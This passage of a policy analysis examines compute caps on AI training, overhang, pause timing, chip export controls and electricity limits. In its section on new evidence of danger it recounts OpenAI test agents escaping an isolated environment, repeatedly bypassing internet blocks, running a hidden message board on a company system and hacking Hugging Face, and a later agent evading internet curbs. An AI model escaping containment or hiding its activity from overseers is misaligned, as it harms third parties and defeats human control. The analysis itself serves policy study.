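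He also wants to keep the overhang small while the cap is in force, because a large one makes enforcement harder. Better methods bring a given capability within reach of smaller clusters, as the last section explained, and chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3× a year. A run at a flat limit therefore gets cheaper every year, so more groups can afford to break the limit, while a run at a limit that doubles yearly gets about 50 percent more expensive each year. A large overhang also makes defection more tempting, since whoever breaks the limit gains a bigger lead. Barnett warns that states expecting a global ban could stockpile chips beforehand.

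The argument's weak point is that nobody knows where the critical windows are, and Calero concedes that people may not recognise one while they are in it. Staying in a window also gives thieves more time to steal a powerful model. He would still consider a complete pause if harm arrives suddenly, if early preparation is nearly as useful as late preparation, if there are no good warning signs, or if preparation takes longer than slow growth allows.

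*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how the timing of a pause affects the risk of catastrophe. The model covers a developer's progress over the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Gan takes the main figures from AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. During a 12-month pause, the developer moves its capability research compute to safety research. Pausing at the very beginning works best, lowering the risk to 15 percent, because the knowledge gained protects against every later model.

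Delaying the pause helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons also lose value as models change. If productivity triples over the period and half the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts in month 9 and leaves a 27 percent risk, only slightly less than the 30 percent from an immediate pause. Calero would probably say that the whole 18 months fall inside a critical window, so the result is weak evidence about a pause years earlier.

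In Gan's model, compute accumulates during a pause, and a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. This is because the developer resumes with more compute and spends less time at the levels where just running the current model is dangerous. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the developer then spends the year with a model that is already dangerous.

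The benefit of the early pause depends on the assumption that an advance in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. People who worry about overhang reject that assumption. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause makes it more likely that one or a few AIs will suddenly become far more capable and gain immense power. If fast advances are much more dangerous than slow ones, the early pause could raise risk in Gan's model too.

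*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) supports a moving cap for a different reason. In its model, people learn about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by waiting, and scaling is irreversible. The firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. Of the policies that achieve this result, it is the only one the regulator would never later want to abandon.

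Bad news can keep the model's cap flat. The model also leaves out the chips that accumulate while the firm waits, and it assumes the regulator's goals never change. In practice, a new government with different goals might repeal a cap overnight, and a large overhang would then become a problem.

### How quickly developers could catch up

The strongest case that overhang is overstated starts with the conditions under which developers could use it. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, a group that studies how technologies develop, set these out in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023). A cap leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if they can then get back to roughly where they would have been without it. He expects an outcome somewhere between a full return to the old trend and a restart at the old pace from where developers stopped, which would never make up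 the lost time.

One reason to doubt a full return is that developers learn from each run. A company would do better at a 10^28 FLOP run if it had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. Successful models also bring in revenue, investors, staff and data, and a developer under a cap would have less of each. Scaling also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing uncertain returns will pay for one step, see how the product sells, and only then decide on the next. Each tenfold increase in compute also lengthens the wait between starting a project and releasing a product.

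*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 blog post, adds that a pause reduces demand for the inputs to AI progress. Companies would invest less in chips, research and supporting software, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the missing work also has to happen in sequence, so money alone couldn't speed it up. According to the post, a pause would leave safety researchers with less time only if developers caught up fast enough afterward. If the last stretch before superintelligence would otherwise have taken two years, developers would need to use up the overhang within months, or perhaps a year at most.

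A critic commenting on the post estimated that a three-year pause would multiply the size of an affordable run by 64 through better chips, by another 64 through better methods, and by 8 through higher spending, or about 32,000 in total. The author replied that this ignored the fall in demand. The critic's figure for chips also looks too high. If chips improve 1.3× a year, methods improve 3× a year, and spending grows as the critic assumed, the total is about 470. If methods instead improve 10× a year, one researcher's guess from the last section, the total is about 18,000. So the critic could be roughly right about the total if methods improve quickly, although a cap on compute alone would not hold back the gains from better methods.

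Other commenters objected more convincingly that a realistic pause would stop only the largest training runs. Companies would still buy chips to run existing models, and researchers would still improve their methods. Lead times would then offer little protection, because developers would already own the hardware. By the rough estimate in the first section, OpenAI's R&D compute is about 10^28 FLOP a year, or 20 times the training compute of Grok 4. A company in that position could do a run many times larger than any publicly known one by postponing its experiments, though its lack of experience would make it harder to get the run to work.

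Reduced demand would matter more under a longer or broader restriction. Calero expects hardware progress to continue almost unchanged through a six-month pause. He thinks weaker demand could slow that progress over five years of limits on R&D compute, because chipmakers improve by producing in large volumes.

How much a cap slows research into new methods also depends on what it limits and how tightly. Barnett's study of past innovations suggests that a cap on training runs alone would not slow this research much. But some ideas need larger models. Calero gives the example of training models to reason, which would not have worked on a model the size of GPT-2, however much compute researchers had for experiments. Developers under a very tight cap could not make such discoveries until it ended, which would slow the catch-up.

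### Evidence from other technologies

There has been no cap on AI compute to observe, so AI Impacts looked for similar cases in other technologies. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where steady growth paused for an outside reason, then rapidly returned to trend because of better inputs, but found no close match.

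The closest case was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Records then rose very quickly for two years, but they didn't quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again. Fibre-optic cables showed the expected shape, but a technical difficulty caused their pause, not an outside restriction. The interwar US Navy came up as another partial case in a LessWrong discussion of the search, though the other great powers' navies did not follow the pattern.

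Temporary bans rarely end with a full return to the earlier rules. After American scientists paused experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, strict guidelines replaced the pause, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it. When a ban is due to expire, its supporters are usually still around, while the industry that opposes it has become poorer. Investors and skilled staff may also have left. AI Impacts concludes that progress after an AI pause would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to jump ahead.

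This is good evidence that a jump isn't inevitable, but it applies less well to a cap on training runs. A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that many technologies are held back by research into them, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which would keep getting cheaper. The land speed case fits this objection. Record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so engine makers kept improving their engines regardless. AI Impacts argues that AI is different because it accounts for so much of the demand for chips. That is true of AI as a whole, but by Epoch AI's estimates the leading labs had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they used much of it to serve customers. A limit on their largest training runs would leave most of the demand for chips in place.

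In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave overhang as a reason to move quickly. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* points out that he later rushed to build far more hardware, and calls his argument an excuse. His behaviour is a reason to distrust his motives, but it isn't evidence of how fast developers would catch up after a cap is lifted.

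### Lifting a cap gradually

One way to prevent a jump is to limit the inputs as well. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a 2026 post on coordinated slowdowns, leaves open whether companies that agree to slow down should also limit how many chips they accumulate. Calero thinks stopping chip factories or restricting research would be very costly.

Governments could instead raise the cap in stages. Stein-Perlman recommends a gradually increasing ceiling over one that simply ends after a while. If the cap rises by a factor of v each year during the release, and unrestricted training would grow by u, the time needed to close the gap is

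years to close the gap = ln(gap) / ln(v / u)

With u = 5 and a cap that rises tenfold a year (v = 10), a 25-fold gap takes 4.6 years to close, and a 6.25-fold gap takes 2.6. If v equals u, developers grow at their old pace and never make up the delay. A government can therefore impose by law the slow recovery that sceptics of overhang expect anyway. But inspectors would have to keep checking training runs for years after politicians had decided the original restriction was no longer needed.

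In Gan's model, a developer whose compute quadruples during a year's pause can then follow its original path, one year late, with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The rest could go to safety research or customers. To enforce this, an inspector would have to tell safety research from capability research, which Gan acknowledges is difficult. AI Futures Project proposes a different kind of gradual release, in which companies would have to wait about nine months after training a model before using it to automate AI research. Each new model would become available for this work in turn, so the restriction would not end on a single date.

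The law should also state what would justify starting the release. Stein-Perlman writes that a cap might end because it expires on a set date, a stated condition is met, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a change of opinion or a scare about a foreign rival. A fixed expiry date is the easiest for companies to exploit, since they can order chips and plan large runs for the following day. A condition based on evidence, such as a demonstrated method for controlling more capable models, is harder to predict and ties the release to the reason for having the cap.

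A credible promise to lift the cap also has a drawback, because it encourages companies to keep investing, which enlarges the overhang. If companies doubted that the cap would ever end, the overhang would be smaller, but they would also invest less in useful chips and research. Raising the cap gradually avoids part of this dilemma, because companies could still plan ahead but could not use a large stockpile of chips to exceed each year's limit.

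## How fixed caps respond to sudden shocks

A regulator can try to forecast how gradual progress will erode a cap, but a shock comes without warning. Its effect depends on which quantity is capped. The table below applies six shocks to caps on four quantities: the FLOP in one training run, a company's yearly R&D compute, the number of chips it owns, and the megawatts its data centres draw.

Before the shock, each cap is binding and the people who set it are content with its level. Afterwards, a cap is too loose if it allows more capability or danger than they intended, too tight if it blocks work they would have wanted to allow, and slack if it no longer holds anyone back. The sizes of the first three shocks are illustrative.

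| Shock | FLOP per training run | Yearly R&D compute | Number of chips | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods become 10 times more efficient | Too loose, 10-fold | Too loose, 10-fold | Too loose, 10-fold | Too loose, 10-fold |
| Chips double in speed at the same power | No change | No change | Too loose, 2-fold | Too loose, 2-fold |
| A company loses half its chips | Probably still binding | Slack | Slack | Slack, or too tight if replacement chips need more power |
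| An emergency needs more AI | Too tight if it needs a large new model | Too tight if it needs much new research | Too tight if use of existing models must more than double | Too tight if use of existing models must more than double |
| New evidence of danger | Too loose | Too loose | Too loose | Too loose |
| A rival outside the cap | Too tight, by an unknown amount | Too tight: halving compute costs about 3 months of lead | Too tight: about 3 months per halving | Too tight: about 3 months per halving |

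### A jump in efficiency

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. By the estimate in the first section, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, took ten times as much, 4 × 10^25. Epoch AI calls the o1 figure speculative because it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used fairly little compute on post-training.

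DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's models on at least some benchmarks. Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, said in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* that R1 had followed o1 by about two months and was probably the best Chinese model he knew of. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

A cap of 10^25 FLOP per training run would have blocked o1 but allowed R1. A regulator who had chosen that level to block models like o1 would have had to lower it below 4 × 10^24 within about two months to block R1 too. If methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold gain should take about two years. MIRI's limit of 10^24 would have blocked both models, and Aguirre's limit of 10^27 would have allowed both.

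The other three caps loosen by the same factor. A developer that needs a tenth of the FLOP also needs a tenth of the chip time and electricity, and can use what it saves to train a more capable model. Barnett mentions the more speculative possibility of a new kind of AI so efficient that compute thresholds stop working altogether.

Much of the dispute about DeepSeek concerned money. The company claimed to have spent only $5.6 million on computing, a figure that the analyst Stacy Rasgon called "categorically false", according to Persuasion's *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Rules of AI*. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of Congress, Gregory Allen objected to comparing that figure with the hundreds of millions that American firms spend on developing models. The dispute over cost matters little for a cap, because the FLOP estimate depends on the number of parameters and tokens, not the price of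 the chips, though it does rely on DeepSeek having reported its tokens honestly.

The allegation that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models matters more. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on their outputs, and OpenAI said it may have done so. If R1 learned from o1, part of the tenfold saving came from compute that OpenAI had already used. Aguirre's counting rule would then add the two totals to get 4.4 × 10^25, which is above a limit of 10^25. And if a worldwide cap had prevented o1, DeepSeek would have had no model that strong to copy, so a worldwide cap would face a smaller shock of this kind.

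Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that copying a stronger model cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. The saving varies by skill. DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to train a model with only 7 billion parameters, which scored 92.8 percent on one mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3 percent. On problems from a harder competition, it scored 55.5 percent, compared with R1's 79.8 percent. A regulator could therefore find that a cap is much too loose for one ability and about right for another.

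### Faster chips and missing chips

Suppose a new chip computes twice as fast as an H100 and draws the same power. A limit of 25 megawatts, which allows about 20,000 H100s before cooling and networking, would then allow as much compute as 40,000 H100s. A limit of 20,000 chips would too. If the new chip also drew twice the power, only the chip limit would allow more compute. If it instead matched the H100's speed at half the power, only the megawatt limit would.

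If a new chip is twice as fast as an H100, a limit in H100-equivalents counts it as two, so the total computing power allowed stays the same. Under the MIRI agreement, the largest unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to 8 of the new chips. But officials would have to rate each new chip model, and its advantage over the H100 may depend on the kind of arithmetic it does.

Faster chips don't change either FLOP cap, but they let developers reach it sooner. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s need about 290 days to perform 10^27 operations. The same number of chips twice as fast would need about 145 days, so inspectors would have half as long to notice an illegal run.

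A loss of chips affects the caps differently. A company that performs 10^28 FLOP of R&D a year, roughly the earlier estimate for OpenAI, could still perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year after losing half its chips, enough for five training runs at Aguirre's limit. That limit would probably still constrain the company, because it could give up experiments to make room for a large run. A cap of 10^28 FLOP on its yearly R&D would not constrain it, and neither would a cap on chips set at its old holdings.

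According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), export controls affect individual training runs less than they affect a whole ecosystem. The United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in late 2026. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that remote access had supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips another fifth. Tencent's president said the company would train its models more slowly and update them later. The biggest companies are thought to have large chip stockpiles, so smaller developers without other income are likely to suffer more. One of them, Zhipu AI, has allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

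A megawatt cap can become too tight in a chip shortage. If a company loses 45 percent of its compute and replaces it with chips that need twice the power for the same work, it needs 45 percent more electricity to do what it did before. Qian says in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap electricity helps Chinese companies run less efficient chips, although it cannot make up for the advanced chips they lack. A megawatt cap would remove that help.

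### An emergency that needs more AI

In July 2026, AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese model that anyone can download. A limit on new training runs would not have affected this defence, because the model already existed. A strict limit imposed years earlier might have prevented the model from being built, but it would probably have prevented the attackers' models too.

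Caps on chips and megawatts cover inference too, so they could hinder a larger response. A company that splits its compute evenly between R&D and inference, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, could double its use of existing models by stopping all R&D. To increase use further, it would have to break the cap, unless the law had an emergency provision of the kind described in a later section.

If the emergency required a large new model, the two FLOP caps would matter as well.

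### New evidence of danger

The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks on its own. OpenAI had given these agents broad hacking assignments to test their abilities. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents.

Warning signs appeared in the spring. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models had reached the open internet by 26 May and that a team at OpenAI noticed. OpenAI blocked that access, but the agents found other ways out during May and June, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. They also turned a company system for storing software packages into a message board. The system failed under the load and staff rebuilt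 it in early July, but the managers in charge did not know about the message board.

The agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, 46 days after they first reached the internet, and did much of the work within 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day without realising that its own agents had done it. On 19 July, OpenAI found the attack on its internal package system. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face already had, and realised that the two incidents were the same.

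OpenAI gave more details at a security conference on 5 August. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it planned to release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The announcement came 38 days after the attack and 12 weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

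On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In September OpenAI paused again after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) says the pause covered other training, evaluation and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models.

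MIRI's compute cap of 10^24 FLOP would almost certainly have prevented the attack by keeping OpenAI from training models as capable as the two involved. These were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model that did most of the work. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP might not have prevented it, because it is unclear whether OpenAI used more than that to train either model.

A compute cap would have done little to prevent the attack once OpenAI had the models. The attack took place during a test, when the models were running rather than being trained. A cap on R&D compute would count the test, but OpenAI could choose which work to cut, and caps on chips or megawatts don't distinguish testing models from serving customers. According to Metz and Stone, OpenAI had trained the unreleased model to be more persistent than many others and to cooperate more with other agents. A FLOP count does not measure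 these traits. The technical report from OpenAI (2026) concludes that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The 46 days between the first warning and the attack were enough time to act, but only for someone who could see what the agents were doing.

People also drew different lessons about future limits. Engadget attributes the incident to failed safeguards in a research setting with limited protections, and doesn't see it as a sign that AI agents are close to taking over. On that view, OpenAI should fix its test environments, and the case for a lower compute cap is weak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet. If he is right, any cap that lets companies train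 agents that capable is too loose.

A flat cap on training runs could still have provided extra time. At the growth rates used in the last section, effective compute grows 15-fold a year without a cap and threefold a year under a flat one. Progress that would have taken 6 to 12 months would take about 15 to 30 under the cap. This assumes that the danger depends on effective training compute and that methods keep improving at the same rate, although Amodei thinks AI is already speeding up AI research.

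The evidence does not show what the new limit should be. Nobody has published a figure for how much compute it takes to produce agents that behave like this, and OpenAI's two pauses covered particular activities and models but set no limit in FLOP. Reassuring evidence would give a regulator a similar problem in the other direction, because a fixed cap would then be too tight.

### A rival outside the cap

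Barnett warns that a country risks falling behind if it alone slows its developers down, and concludes that lasting restraint needs international verification. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China.

In 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk examined what would happen to Chinese AI if only the United States slowed down. It started from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. The institute calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how compute and capability have been related in the past, but estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models.

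If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio R, each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each is worth 13 / 4, or 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂ R

Halving American compute reduces R from 16 to 8 and the lead from 13 months to 9.75. Each further halving shortens the lead by about another 3 months.

How much of the lead would remain after copying depends on whether copying closes a fixed number of months or a fixed share of the lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months. If distillation always closed 6.5 months of the lead, the United States would lose its lead once its compute fell to a quarter of the present level. If it always closed half of the lead, some lead would remain until the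 two sides had equal compute. The first assumption is probably too pessimistic, because a smaller lead leaves less to copy. In both columns the lead stops at zero, because copying alone does not take a developer past the model it copies.

| American compute | Ratio to Chinese compute | Lead from compute alone (months) | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying is worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
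| All | 16 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8 | 9.75 | 4.9 | 3.25 |
| A quarter | 4 | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 |
| An eighth | 2 | 3.25 | 1.6 | 0 |

ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on American compute would eliminate much of the US lead over China, but probably not all of it. It also suggests that China probably benefits from following closely in more ways than distillation. For example, a follower can buy training data and practice environments months later for a fraction of the price. Slower progress at the American frontier would reduce these benefits too.

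The estimate of 3 months lost per halving of compute is plausible but uncertain. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it doubles about every 3.1 months, which is close to that estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* instead equates ten times as much compute with a lead of one to two years. By the same logarithmic rule, each halving would then lose between 3.6 and 7.2 months.

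The ratio of 16 is also uncertain. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States has 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China has 14 percent, a ratio of about 5. At 3.25 months per doubling, that gives a lead of just under 8 months, which would leave little to be explained by distillation. But the Federal Reserve analysis counts all the compute in each country, while the institute's figure covers the leading labs.

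The evidence on distillation is thin. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined Anthropic's disclosures about three Chinese developers' use of its Claude models. It judged the effects very mixed and noted that any use Anthropic did not track is hard to know about. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports another researcher's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the defences last, which Anthropic doubts, the United States could give up more compute and keep the same lead.

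More seriously, the calculation treats the loss as happening once, but a fixed cap keeps American compute constant while Chinese compute grows. If Chinese compute doubled every year, the lead from compute would shrink by 3.25 months a year and disappear after four years. If it grew fivefold a year, the lead would disappear in under two years. Tighter export limits make the slower rate more likely, but an American chip cap could also free chips for foreign companies to buy or rent. Epoch AI adds that companies with more compute may soon be able to run more AI systems to speed up their own research. Each halving of compute would then reduce the lead by more than past data suggest.

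The cap on single training runs is the hardest to assess. The 13-month estimate is based on the labs' total compute, and this cap would still let American labs use their compute for experiments and inference. But a strict limit could set them back more than estimated with the formula. If only the United States adopted MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, its developers could not legally do a training run as large as DeepSeek's 2024 run for V3.

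Whether a loss of three months is acceptable depends on the size of the lead, which varies. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Losing three months would cut the average lead to four months and the minimum to one. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an American government agency put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind in May 2026 and said the gap was widening, while an independent index showed it holding steady. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, and none of them had a clear answer.

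## Fixed limits on chip exports and data-centre electricity

The American lead over China rests partly on limits that the United States has placed on chip exports since 2022. Those limits, and several governments' restrictions on electricity for data centres, are the closest real examples to a compute cap. They show how quickly companies adapt to a fixed limit and how slowly officials revise one. They are weaker evidence about how a cap on training would affect AI as a whole, because the chips can often be sold to other buyers and the data centres built in other places. Few of the officials involved were trying to slow AI everywhere. American officials wanted to hold back China, and electricity officials wanted to protect their grids.

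### Chips designed to fit under the limit

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. BIS normally refused these licences. The rule covered a chip only if it reached both a limit on arithmetic performance and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips.

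In October 2022, the US restricted exports to China of chips that reached two limits, one on arithmetic speed and one of 600 gigabytes per second on data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800, a similar version of the H100. Slower data exchange matters most when thousands of chips train one model together, but good engineers can partly make up for it, as DeepSeek's did when they trained V3 on H800s.

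In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and set a limit of 4,800 on a chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The TPP calculation uses whichever precision gives the highest result. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,832. BIS also limited TPP per square millimetre of chip so that companies couldn't split a forbidden chip into several smaller legal ones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) mentions press reports that officials would update the rules at least once a year.

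By November 2023, the press was reporting that Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20. The new limit for a chip of its density began at 2,400 TPP, and the H20 had 2,368. That is only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but the H20 had faster memory, and memory speed often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model. BIS required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed in July to let Nvidia sell it.

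Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The October 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. BIS did not explicitly address such rentals until November 2026.

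| Way around the limit | When it became available | Correction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | November 2022 | New rule announced in October 2023, in force in November | 11 to 12 months |
| H20 | Reported in November 2023 | Licence required from April 2025, sales allowed again from July | 17 months |
| Renting chips outside China | October 2023 at the latest | New rule in force in November 2026 | 37 months |

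Nvidia took about a month to announce the A800, while each correction to the rules took about a year or more. Most of that delay must have come from recognising the problem and agreeing on what to do, because American export law lets BIS change these rules without advance notice or public comment, and a rule can take effect on the day it is published.

Similar delays would loosen a cap on training compute. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the effective compute allowed under a fixed cap would grow 3-fold in 12 months, almost 5-fold in 17, and about 30-fold in 37.

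The corrections also changed which quantities BIS limited. In 2023 it replaced data exchange with TPP and density, and by 2026 it was also limiting memory speed. Each time, Nvidia had reduced the limited quantity while keeping other features that made the chip useful. A cap on training FLOP would have the same weakness if it left out distillation, post-training or some kinds of arithmetic.

### Limits on rented computing

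The November 2026 rule requires a licence for sending covered chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to a company with its headquarters in China or certain other countries. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the total can include computing power from several data centres if they share workloads. The rule also applies to covered chips a data centre already has if the operator later starts providing this kind of access.

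The threshold is low compared with the largest clusters, but 758 H100s could still train a useful model. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would take about four months to match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. A company might also rent from several unconnected data centres.

According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The requirement exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. This leaves one common use of AI chips unrestricted, but inspectors then have to know what the chips are being used for.

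BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already banned these rentals, which companies had offered for three years in the belief that they were legal. If a compute cap were this ambiguous, developers might not know whether a run was legal until long after they had finished it.

Smuggling has also weakened the export limits. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the parameters of leading open Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If this method is reliable, inspectors could use it to detect some violations, but only in models that developers publish.

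### Country caps that never took effect

The clearest attempt to cap computing power by country was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and its close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying the most advanced ones. The rule capped how much computing power each remaining country could buy.

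Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* describes a draft from December 2024 that capped each country in the middle group at 507 million TPP in 2025, rising to 1,020 million by 2027. The final rule replaced this schedule with a single allocation of 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* (2025). A country could double its allocation by signing an agreement with the United States.

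Companies could avoid the country cap by having their data centres approved as "validated end users". They would have to meet strict security standards, including outside audits, and could then build much larger clusters. In the draft, the limit for an approved cluster rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million (about 320,000) at the start of 2027. The White House's summary of the final rule also gave 320,000 as the eventual limit.

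BIS chose the draft schedule to keep approved clusters about 12 months behind the largest ones it expected companies to build for training. The limit grew eightfold in two years, or 2.8-fold a year. If the forecast was right, the permitted cluster would stay a little over a third the size of the largest. But Transformer points out that training compute had been growing about 4.5-fold a year. Because the schedule was set in advance, it would not have adjusted if the largest clusters had grown that fast, and the permitted one would have fallen to about a seventh of their size after two years.

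Other limits in the rule were set as shares of a company's total AI computing power, so a company that doubled its total could double what it put abroad. An approved company from an allied country could put no more than a quarter of its computing power outside the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group, down from 10 percent in the draft. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

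The draft also required a licence to export the unpublished parameters of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted any model less powerful than the best one with public parameters, since foreign buyers could already download that better model. The exemption would have raised the threshold automatically as public models improved, but officials would have had to decide how to compare models.

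Critics of the rule argued that capping American exports would give Chinese chipmakers a chance to win foreign customers. Transformer considered this unlikely, because Chinese chips were much worse and China could not make enough of them. None of the 50 largest AI clusters used Chinese chips. Transformer took more seriously the complaint that the security standards would be expensive to meet.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and some security requirements were due to start in January 2026. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the agency calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". BIS promised a simpler replacement.

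Replacing the Diffusion Rule took 18 months. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November 2026 rule that restricts rented computing also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and ended its approval route for data centres. BIS now requires licences for exports to countries it considers likely to pass chips on, including Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, rather than running a worldwide licensing system. There are exceptions for some American companies.

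The country caps never took effect, so nobody knows whether they would have restricted chip purchases or whether their levels were sensible. A change of administration ended them within four months, without any new discovery about AI. The episode shows that an announced cap may have little effect on companies' plans if they expect a new government to drop it.

### A limit tied to American sales

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so its TPP is more than six times the H20's. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that some American officials worried that strict limits were encouraging Huawei and other Chinese companies to develop better chips. They hoped that selling China an older American chip would slow this development, while the newest chips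 remained unavailable there.

The formal rule followed in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) confirms that it tied the volume of exports to American sales:

units of a chip model shipped to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × units of that model shipped to US customers for use in the United States

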